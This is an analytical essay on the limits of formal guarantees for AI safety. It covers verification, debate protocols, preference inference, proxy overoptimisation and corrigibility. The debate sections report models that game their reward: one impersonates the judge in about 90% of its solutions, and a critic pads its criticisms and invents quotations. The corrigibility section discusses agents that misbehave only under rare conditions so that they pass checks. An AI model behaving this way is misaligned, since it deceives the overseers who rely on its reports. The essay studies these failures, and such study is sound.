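Hardware can also violate the model. Proofs about programs normally assume that memory keeps whatever a program stores there. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Yoongu Kim and colleagues (2014) showed that a program can change data it has no permission to touch by repeatedly reading nearby rows of a memory chip, and they caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. Before that discovery, a flawless proof could still have given no protection against the attack. Tegmark and Omohundro propose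 verifying the hardware too, but the proof would then rest on a model of the chip's physics.

The physical world outside the computer is harder still to model. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an essay that defends the approach for narrow uses, describes what a proof could look like for a car. A neural network would drive, and a simple verified program would block any manoeuvre that broke a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule sets the distance to the car in front. Suppose both cars travel at speed v. The rear car takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the rear car doesn't speed up before it brakes, the minimum safe distance is

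d = vt + v²/2b − v²/2B

At 30 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the required gap is about 34 metres. If worn tyres reduced b, the rear car's braking, to 4, the required gap would be about 71 metres, so a car that kept 34 metres could hit the car in front. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about the rear car's braking would be false.

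Engineers can measure how often tyres and sensors fail and include those rates in a guarantee, but they can't do the same for deliberate interference. The essay acknowledges that somebody could hide a stop sign or paint a car so that sensors miss it, and that a strongly superhuman AI might find edge cases or exploit new physics. A superintelligence can't change whether a theorem is true, but it may be able to act where the theorem's assumptions don't hold.

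Finally, the proof has to be about the right claim. The driving rules guarantee only that the car won't cause a crash. The essay argues that nobody can promise more, since a reckless driver can always ram a careful one. For DNA synthesis, Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proving a sequence harmless would require a model of the human body far beyond anything that exists. The essay suggests proving the easier claim that the machine screened every order. That guarantee is feasible and worth having, but a new pathogen might pass the screening.

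I would trust such proofs most for components with settled specifications, such as an operating system or a lock on a laboratory machine. Many other questions, such as whether a research plan is sound, have no formal specification, so human judgment is the only available standard.

### Questions that a liar cannot prepare for

A checker can verify more if it can ask questions. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true (Chen, Kalai and Xi, *How to Avoid Debate*, 2026).

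Suppose the verifier is colour-blind and holds two balls that look identical to her. The prover says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The prover can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, with a half chance of being right each time. His chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

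Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier, which here happens every time. Soundness means that if the claim is false, any prover has only a small chance of convincing her, here one in a million. Intelligence doesn't help the prover as long as he can't predict or observe the coin tosses.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a verifier with limited time can check any claim in PSPACE this way. PSPACE covers every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the solution takes exponentially long. But Shamir's method turns the claim into equations, so it needs a complete mathematical definition of the computation. A person can answer a question, but nobody can write out the procedure that produced the answer, so human judgment is what theorists call a black box. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving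 and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult a black box.

### Two debaters and a judge

Suppose an AI drafts a contract with 10,000 clauses, and one bad clause would ruin it. A lawyer who reads 100 random clauses has only a 1% chance of finding the bad one. But if a second AI earns a reward for finding faults, it can point to the bad one, and the lawyer needs to read only that clause.

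In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AIs defend opposing answers, a person judge the debate, and training reward the winner. A debater can attack one part of the opponent's argument, then one part of the reply, until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. With perfect play, debate works for every problem in PSPACE, even with a black-box judge. But perfect play may require unlimited computing power, which no real AI has.

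Doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 method by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, removes that requirement. In its simplest form, one debater writes out the whole argument, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant no matter how long the argument is.

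The method can also handle questions on which people disagree. Suppose an AI debater is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and it excludes one study as flawed. It must estimate how many people would agree, say three quarters. If the other debater disputes the estimate, human raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if roughly three quarters of them agree. The method is efficient only if small shifts in the raters' opinions don't change the final conclusion much.

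Doubly-efficient debate assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and write out an argument in which a person could check every step. A contract fits these assumptions well, but it is less clear that an AI could write out such an argument for a plan based on knowledge it can't put into words.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with s logic gates can answer a question, a judge can decide a debate about it by reading at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate. For a million gates, that is 23 bits.

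### A flaw that neither side can find

Debaters could save much more work by leaving most of the argument unwritten and expanding only the part in dispute. But a dishonest debater can then offer an argument with a flaw nobody can locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early debate experiments.

Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large secret primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without finding them, so both debaters know the claim is false. The liar argues that no number from 2 to 10^300 divides it, splits that range into ten parts, and claims that none contains a factor. To win, the honest debater must pick the part with the factor, then the right tenth of that part, and so on for about 300 rounds. That amounts to factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do quickly.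 Random choices would succeed about once in 10^300 debates.

In this case the judge could rely on the quick test. The danger comes from arguments that have no such test, where the honest debater can tell that something is wrong but can't show the judge where.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover splits the claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten parts a 10% chance of containing a factor. A lying prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't reliably pick an estimate that is badly wrong, and it earns very little.

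The theorem shows that an honest prover can secure a minimum average reward if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have little effect on the conclusion. It also shows that for any dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computation can keep that prover's average reward low. If every argument for a true claim is unstable, the honest prover loses, so instability leads to true claims being rejected rather than false ones being accepted.

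"Comparable" is a loose description, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, so each step of the argument can have only a few subclaims. The theorem also proves only that a good estimator exists. The proof's procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds one.

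The first version of the theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. A July 2026 revision credits three new co-authors with finding and fixing the error. By contrast, the 2023 theorem about judges who disagree has a proof in Lean, which would expose this kind of mistake.

### Claims that can survive a few errors

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since found a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a claim that most of the papers on some question support a certain conclusion. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the first debater, Alice, says that 66 support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17. The second debater, Bob, doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 26% chance of exposing an error,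 and ten such checks would expose at least one about 95% of the time.

If Alice says that only 50 papers support the conclusion, a single error could reverse the result, and each random check might have only a 2% chance of finding that error. The protocol lets Bob object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error, in which case she loses.

An argument may have several levels, since whether a paper supports the conclusion can depend on many smaller claims. If Bob's chance is at least 1/ρ at each of d levels, he exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five levels, he exposes it at least once in 1,024 debates on average, whereas checking everything could require 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, judgments. Unlike prover–estimator debate, the protocol has a guarantee for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

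Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do substantially better while it treats human judgment as a black box. This is a problem for many safety claims. For example, "Nothing in this plan is dangerous" is as sensitive as a claim can be, because a single dangerous step makes it false. Debate can still help if the critic has its own way of finding the dangerous step, but finding it through random checks would take a large number of them.

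A second debater may be unnecessary for claims that tolerate errors. Chen and colleagues criticise debate for assuming that the two AIs are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. They show that a single prover is enough if the conclusion stays the same when a small share of the human judgments change. The verifier can then check a random sample of those judgments. Unlike debate, their method requires a fixed description of the whole computation in advance. For mathematical claims, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring a proof in Lean and keeping debate for less exact questions.

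### When the judge makes mistakes

These debate theorems treat human judgment as the standard of truth, so they guarantee at most that the outcome matches what people would say about each part. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for a person making mistakes when carrying out a check. Its guarantees depend on how often the person makes such mistakes and how often a check passes a false claim, and somebody has to measure both rates for each use.

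Experiments with debate have had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticisms. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. Rebuttals after the first criticism made no measurable difference.

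*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not improve it. The gain is encouraging, but each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

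Rhetoric can move judges towards the right answer or the wrong one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the evidence. This shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The right and wrong sides were given these tactics equally often. The experiment included only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But training a debater to win would also select for whatever sways the judge.

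Kenton, Janzer and colleagues observed this selection directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge's verdicts set the reward, and an answer key was used only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and accuracy later fell while the reward rose.

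With a critic trained alongside it, the model reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. More importantly, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak, which helps developers who have no answer key and so can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, even though one version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. They restored the balance in the main experiment by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but a critic may need more words to explain a subtle error.

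## Guarantees when the target has no formal definition

A proof checker checks a proof against a theorem that somebody has written out exactly, whereas a debate judge can check arguments only against an opinion.

Another reason not to rely on computer science's record is that each workaround weakens one part of a problem but leaves the definition of success unchanged. A compiler that raises false alarms still has an exact rule for what counts as an error. Computers that toss coins may take longer to agree, but the requirement that no two of them decide differently still has to hold. A round trip 50% longer than the shortest one still visits every city, and anyone can measure its length. Nobody has written "the AI acts in accordance with human values" in a form that a program could check, so any guarantee has to cover a substitute, such as the approval of human raters, and the substitute may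 be a poor one.

This argument rests on three separate problems. People disagree about what an AI should aim for, nobody can infer even one person's aims from behaviour without making assumptions, and a written specification can differ from what its writers meant. An AI that served only one person would avoid the disagreement, but its makers would still have to find out what that person wanted and write it down.

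### People who want different things

Großmann argues that alignment is not well defined, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can conflict even in small matters. Suppose someone asks an AI to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon, and that flight involves a night in an airport. Booking it would follow the instruction, but the person probably intended a direct flight that costs slightly more. Staying at home and paying off a debt might serve their interests best.

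Even a group's majority may have no consistent preference. Suppose one person ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy an AI picks, a majority would prefer another.

Narrow technical tasks involve such choices too. Großmann mentions a 2016 method for removing bias from word associations. It cut the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the link between "queen" and "female". Somebody had to decide that the first link was a harmful stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning.

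An AI can also change the values by which people will later judge it, which Großmann calls performative target shift. If success means that people approve afterwards, the AI can succeed by changing what they approve of. A developer can prevent this by fixing the target in advance, but then the AI keeps serving views that people may have had good reason to abandon.

One reply is to aim for whatever a fair process decides. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that someone must still define a fair process. Someone must, but defining a process is often easier than defining the correct values. Electoral law, for example, is exact enough for a court to apply, even though voters disagree about much else. If a guarantee were defined by such a process, even people who lost the vote would know what it covered.

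### What behaviour leaves open

If nobody can write down what people want, an AI might learn it by watching them, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that watching people is not enough to infer their preferences.

Suppose Ana buys a lottery ticket every week. She may enjoy the draw enough to find the ticket worth the price, or she may want to be rich and misjudge the odds. An observer can't tell what she wants without some idea of how well she pursues it.

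Armstrong and Mindermann represent what a person wants by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation. A planner p, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns the reward function into behaviour. If π is the person's behaviour, then an explanation of it is any pair for which

p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that produces the behaviour whatever reward function it receives. The theorem holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

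Scientists usually get rid of silly explanations by preferring simple ones. The paper's main result is that this doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and they consider three explanations that nobody would accept:

- The person wants nothing, and does π anyway.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always does what they want most.
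- The person wants to do anything else, and always does what they want least.

Describing any of these explanations takes little more than describing π. No other explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function produces π, so it also contains a description of π. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to include facts about human error, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine.

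For every explanation, there is also another that predicts the same behaviour with the opposite reward function. It reverses the sign of the reward function and has the planner reverse it back, which makes the program only slightly longer. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether people want something or its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and they support this with examples. The mirror-image argument doesn't depend on that conjecture, but it does assume a reasonable programming language, since an odd one could encode any explanation briefly.

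An AI that knows only the behaviour can't limit the damage by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

One could ask Ana. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds with identical records of a person's past but different best actions. Any procedure that relies only on the record is wrong at least half the time in at least one of these worlds, however long the record is. A reliable statement from the person can settle which action is best. But treating Ana's statements as reliable is also an assumption about her planner, though usually a sensible one.

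The human comparisons used to train language models have the same weakness. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a rater who chooses between two answers, i and j. The log-odds of choosing i are

ℓ = η + β(v_i − v_j)

Here v_i and v_j are the values the rater would place on the answers after careful thought, β is the attention the rater pays, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. If raters choose i 73% of the time, ℓ is about 1. With β = 1, this result fits raters who value i one unit more and have no default equally as well as raters who value j one unit more but have a default of 2 in favour of i. More comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish these cases.

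Methods that do work add an assumption. Economists have the same problem when they infer preferences from choices, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one of their solutions, in which researchers inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves by assuming that the players want to win the game. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes work that uses tasks with a known goal, such as driving without hitting obstacles, to learn how people err. Applying the result elsewhere assumes that people make similar errors when their goals are unknown. How much an observer can learn depends heavily on the assumption. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that an agent gradually learning to act well may reveal only its favourite action in each situation. If its errors follow a particular random pattern, an observer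 can recover much more.

People regularly guess what others want, and they are often right. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A language model trained on human writing presumably learns many of these assumptions, so the theorem is no reason to expect AI to be bad at guessing what people want.

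A guarantee is harder to obtain when the target has no formal definition. Cryptographers gain confidence in a hardness assumption when many people try to refute it by finding a fast algorithm and fail. But when two normative assumptions imply the same behaviour, observing behaviour cannot show which one is correct.

### What "verified" tells a programmer

Even if people agreed on what they wanted, they would still have to write it down for a checker, and computer scientists have argued about that step for decades. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that attempts to prove programs correct were bound to fail. They argued mainly that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read, simplify and use its proof, whereas nobody would ever read a 20,000-line proof about a program. Their examples of mathematicians'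 errors included Hans Rademacher's supposed solution of the Riemann hypothesis in 1945, which *Time* magazine announced.

This prediction now looks wrong. In November 2026, Alpöge, working with Claude, found a Lean proof of that hypothesis. The proof was too long for anyone to read, but people could accept it because computers had checked every step.

De Millo and colleagues also had a logical objection, which has held up better. The requirement for a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other "must necessarily be informal". A proof can't cover that step, because a proof needs a formal statement to start from. The step can also be large. The payroll of the French national railways needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and a specification of that size can contain as many mistakes as a program.

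Comparing a program with its specification is also a weaker test when the two aren't independent. When a program fails during development, programmers often change it to fit the specification, or change the specification to fit what they learned. A "VERIFIED" message therefore shows that the program matches its specification, but not whether the program is safe or what it will do outside the conditions the specification describes.

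Leslie Lamport replied to the article in his *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later credited it with excellent observations but thought it had reached some wrong conclusions. In his view, it compared a reasonable kind of engineering that ignored verification with a version of verification that only its most naive supporters believed in. A careful verifier claims only that the program matches the specification, which is still worth knowing.

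Brian Cantwell Smith gave an example of the gap in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). In October 1960, an American early-warning radar in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. It had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when deciding how the system should treat echoes. A proof that the software met its specification wouldn't have helped, because the specification left out the moon too. Smith argued that such a proof compares two descriptions, the program and its specification, while people care about how those descriptions relate to the world.

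James Fetzer added in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof can cover only an abstract program, and that only experiments can show how a physical machine behaves. Later evidence supported his point, when programs were found to change the contents of some memory chips by reading neighbouring rows.

Most software works despite the informal step because people notice the mistakes. An employee who receives the wrong pay complains, and somebody corrects the specification. This works less well when the mistake looks like success. An AI trained to get high ratings can get them with work that looks good to the raters but is bad in ways they can't see.

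### Twice the best, or no bound at all

A roughly correct specification might be good enough if "roughly" had a precise meaning, as it does for approximation algorithms. Suppose a museum wants to cover every corridor with as few cameras as possible, placing them only at junctions. Finding the minimum is NP-hard. A quick method is to pick any corridor without a camera, put cameras at both ends, and repeat until every corridor has one. No two of the picked corridors share a junction, so even the best layout needs a different camera for each. The method uses two for each, so it never uses more than twice the minimum.

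The museum gets this guarantee without knowing the minimum, but the proof depends on a quantity that anyone can count and a limit below which no layout can bring it. Nobody has such a quantity or limit for "how well this plan serves human values".

A guarantee for a proxy, meaning a stand-in for the real target, would need something similar. Let U be the true value of a plan and P the proxy's score, and suppose that they never differ by more than ε on any plan. If x̂ is the plan that the proxy scores highest and x* is the truly best one, then

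U(x̂) ≥ P(x̂) − ε ≥ P(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

If a proxy is within ε of the target's true value on every plan, optimising the proxy loses at most 2ε. The difficulty is meeting that condition on every plan. A proxy could be exactly right about 999,999 plans out of a million and rate the last one, a disaster, as the best. Its average error would be tiny, but an AI that searched for the highest score would choose the disaster.

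*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) shows that it is hard to guarantee that improving the proxy never makes the true score worse. If a system can choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, the guarantee holds only when the proxy and the true score rank all behaviours the same way, or when one of them is constant. Developers may be able to make the guarantee easier to achieve by limiting which behaviours are available.

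Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter model as the true judge in place of human raters. They trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, then had a language model generate many answers and kept the one that an imitator scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the imitator's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while the true judge's score rose at first and then fell.

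They fitted the gain in the true score with the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the original ones, and α and β depend on the imitator. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β). If the curve continues, the gain reaches zero at twice that value of d, and beyond that the selected answers are worse than unselected ones. Larger imitators did better but showed the same pattern.

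Later work has found similar failures in other settings. Großmann cites two studies. Khalaf and colleagues (2025) examined selecting among several answers when a system is in use, and Gopalan and colleagues (2026) examined a training method without a separate reward model. In the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model without a critic also lost accuracy while its reward rose.

Gao and his co-authors could see where the true score peaked because they had built the true judge. A developer who has only the proxy sees a score that keeps improving. Stopping early is sensible, and developers limit how far training can move a model, but they have to choose the limit without knowing where the peak is.

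### How cryptographers defined a secret

In *My research methodology*, Christiano replies that alignment may lack a formal definition only because the field is young. He describes early modern cryptography as telling stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret. Researchers on zero-knowledge proofs likewise worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they had formal definitions. Both fields later produced exact theorems.

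The definition that replaced the stories about secrets is semantic security, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984). An encryption scheme has it if whatever an eavesdropper with limited computing time can work out about a message from the encrypted text, they could have worked out almost as well without the text. An equivalent version is a game:

1. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length.
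2. The sender encrypts one of them, chosen by a coin toss.
3. The attacker guesses which one it was.

The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker guesses right with probability noticeably above one half. "Noticeably" is also defined exactly, since the attacker's advantage over one half must eventually fall below 1/n^k for every k as the key length n grows.

The definition exposed a weakness that was easy to miss in older accounts of security. If a public-key scheme always encrypts the same message in the same way, an eavesdropper who expects either "yes" or "no" can encrypt both with the public key and see which matches, learning the whole message without finding the private key. Any public-key scheme that meets the definition must therefore use randomness when encrypting.

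In a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier learns nothing, by definition, if she could have produced a convincing record of the conversation without the prover. In the game with the coloured balls, she already knows whether she swapped them, so she could write out the right answers herself. She learns only that the prover can tell the balls apart.

An informal start doesn't show that a formal definition is impossible, but alignment may not get one as encryption did. Semantic security protects every fact about the message, so nobody has to decide which facts are important. A useful AI has to change some facts about the world, so a definition of alignment would have to distinguish acceptable changes from unacceptable ones.

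Defining a goal precisely can also reveal that it cannot be fully achieved. Programmers had long wanted to scramble a program so that people could run it but learn nothing else from it. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues made the natural version of this idea precise and proved that no method achieves it for every program. Cryptographers then turned to weaker definitions, some of which have proved very useful. Christiano would count a similar impossibility result for alignment as a partial success, since it would show where the difficulty lies.

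He concedes that the alignment problem is "incredibly imprecise" by the standards of theory. A theorist can list every point and link in a difficult network, but nobody can specify every detail of a story about the world. He thinks this is usually a difference of degree, because theorists seldom write out the whole network either, and people can make the important parts of a failure story exact. He adds that very few people have tried his approach, so it's too early to say that alignment is taking unusually long to formalise.

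Christiano wants to rule out AI that deceives people and resists correction, which is a narrower target than human values. This helps his case, because deception and control, like security, concern who knows what and who can do what.

### Aligning to fewer things

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) tries to calculate how hard a broad target is to reach. He models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some AI, about M objectives. For each objective, the agents exchange messages until their estimates of its value differ by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. He assumes the agents are rational, have unlimited computing time and want to agree, so he expects real cases to be harder.

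His protocol needs a number of messages of the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

where D is the number of possible states of the world in a task. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a state, D is about 10^30, which makes the protocol useless. That figure is an upper bound, so a better protocol might need far less. For protocols of every kind, he gives a lower bound of the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits for some choices of objectives, and concludes that nothing can avoid the cost of very many objectives or agents.

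Part of that proof appears to be wrong. It adds up the number of bits that each pair of agents must exchange, but one message can serve many pairs. In Nayebi's own example, each objective depends on the sum of one private number per agent. The agents could pass a running total down a line and then pass the answer back. This takes about 2N messages, so the example doesn't support the factor of N².

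The dependence on M, the number of objectives, is sounder, but it is only proportional. A thousand objectives take a thousand times as much work as one, and the total becomes prohibitive only if the number of separate values is astronomical. The objectives in his example also have nothing in common, so agreeing on one doesn't help with the next. Human values overlap a great deal, and learning how people feel about pain gives an AI some information about their views on cruelty, medicine and boxing. The result is a reason to keep the list of values short, but it doesn't show that a long list is infeasible.

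Nayebi's short list appears in a second paper. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, aims for corrigibility, meaning that people can still correct the system or shut it down. The assistant receives five scores, in order of priority:

1. It waits for human approval before acting.
2. It keeps its off switch working.
3. It tells the truth.
4. It avoids closing off future options.
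5. It does its task well.

The weights ensure that doing the task better can never make up for failing on one of the safety scores. In a single-round game, the assistant can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. Nayebi proves that the best policy is always to wait, leave the switch alone and send only true messages. People who disagree about much else could want such an assistant, and each score has a mathematical definition.

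The narrow target leaves out a lot. Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant can still do harm. In the proof, the supervisor approves everything, so the assistant waits, tells the truth, receives approval and carries out a harmful task. The gap between a specification and its meaning also appears on a smaller scale in the truthfulness score, which measures whether every sentence is true. A set of true sentences that misleads the supervisor can therefore get full marks.

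A real assistant would have to learn these scores from data. The paper's abstract describes the learning error as an average, but the theorems assume that the learned total is close to the true total in every possible history. This stronger condition makes proxies safe to optimise, but ordinary testing can't establish it.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. If rewards have no cap, the proof for many rounds works only if the assistant values a reward in the next round less than a third as much as one now. At 30%, the bound on failure multiplies the error by a factor about 73,000 times as large for ten rounds as for one.

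Nayebi also asks whether anyone could check an agent that an attacker may have altered. This is impossible in general, because an agent could misbehave exactly when some arbitrary program halts. He therefore limits the check to a fixed number of steps, comparable in length to current safety tests. The checker runs the agent in simulation many times and estimates how often it breaks the rules. This takes a manageable amount of computing time and can also protect private data.

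However, the check establishes less than the paper's definition requires. Under the definition, an agent is safe only if its chance of breaking the rules within the time limit is zero, but the check passes any agent whose estimated rate is below one in four. An agent that broke the rules in one run out of twenty would normally pass.

No efficient check is likely to meet the definition in full. For example, an agent could guess random values for the variables of a SAT formula and misbehave if they make it true. Its chance of misbehaving is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution, so the check would have to solve SAT, and few computer scientists expect a fast method for that, even one that uses randomness. Repeated runs can provide an upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour, and more runs will lower that limit, as long as the agent behaves the same way in the simulation as in use.

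### Whether narrow guarantees add up

Großmann accepts that developers can meet narrow, exact objectives under restricted conditions, but he argues that this is not a general solution. He imagines a small group of hackers attacking a system built on software they don't know. An AI explains how the software is organised, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. Each piece of help is acceptable on its own, but together they make the attack possible. An assistant with Nayebi's five scores could give all of this help, because the hackers are the people whose approval it waits for.

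He also cites experiments on groups of AI agents. Shen and colleagues (2026) built organisations of agents from models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The organisations achieved business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that the studies he cites define alignment in different ways, and that none of them first established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies are evidence that the effects of present-day training don't reliably carry over to groups, which is a weaker claim than that no guarantee could carry over.

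Großmann also expects too much of a guarantee when he objects that an aligned system could still contribute to harm in society. Working brakes don't guarantee that a town will have no road deaths, but people still have good reason to test them. He would probably agree, since he considers alignment research useful and objects mainly to treating it as a complete solution.

Cryptographers have had the same trouble combining guarantees. Oded Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk proved in the 1990s that two protocols that are each zero-knowledge can lose that property when they run side by side. In 2001, Ran Canetti published a stronger definition, universal composability, under which a protocol stays secure whatever else runs alongside it. The definition compares the protocol with an ideal version in which a party that everyone trusts carries out the task, so somebody has to describe the ideal version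 exactly. Engineers could probably write that description for an agent and its off switch, but nobody knows how to write one for an agent and the labour market.

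## Learning from failure when some failures cannot be undone

Most working software became reliable because programmers released it, saw what went wrong and fixed it, without needing a proof or a complete specification.

A company might release a new version of a payment app to 1% of its users first. If crash reports rise, engineers withdraw the version, reproduce the crash on their own machines and change a few lines of code. They also add a test so the same fault can't return unnoticed. After a few hundred rounds, the remaining faults are rare.

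Test-and-patch works only if people notice failures, survive them and can still make repairs, and learn something that applies to the next version. A payment app usually meets these conditions easily. The app sends crash reports, refunds undo most of the harm, and the next version is nearly the same program, so lessons from the last one still apply.

Even ordinary software failures can be hard to undo. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again at every restart before they could download the corrected version, so technicians had to repair them in person.

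### When small mistakes are all that can happen

Christiano has described conditions under which retraining an AI on its mistakes should be enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long time matters. The exact version uses three quantities:

- ρ is the most harm that one decision can do, assuming the system decides well ever after.
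- k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining on any one of them takes effect.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The target is for the system's total result to fall short of an aligned system's by at most O(ρk√T), meaning some constant times ρk√T.

Suppose everything at stake is worth 1,000,000 units, k is 100 and T is 10,000, so √T is 100. Ignoring the constant, the possible shortfall is:

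- with ρ = 1: 1 × 100 × 100 = 10,000 units, or 1% of the total
- with ρ = 100: 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 units, or everything

The system learns equally fast whether or not its failures can be undone, but when they can't, everything it was meant to protect may be gone by the time it has learned.

Even with ρ = 1, the bound after 10,000 decisions is no better than having no retraining, since losing one unit on every decision also adds up to 10,000. After 1,000,000 decisions, the bound is 100,000 units, while a system that never learned could have lost 1,000,000. The bound on the average shortfall per decision is ρk/√T, which keeps falling as the system runs.

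The square root comes from the theory of online learning, which studies learners that correct themselves as they go. Because ρ is calculated assuming good decisions afterwards, the total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls from single decisions. Suppose the learner adjusts by a step of size η after each decision. Small steps are slow to correct a bad start, which adds about A/η to the total shortfall, while large steps overreact to each case, which adds about BηT, where A and B are constants. The sum of these two terms is smallest when η is proportional to 1/√T, and it is then proportional to √T.

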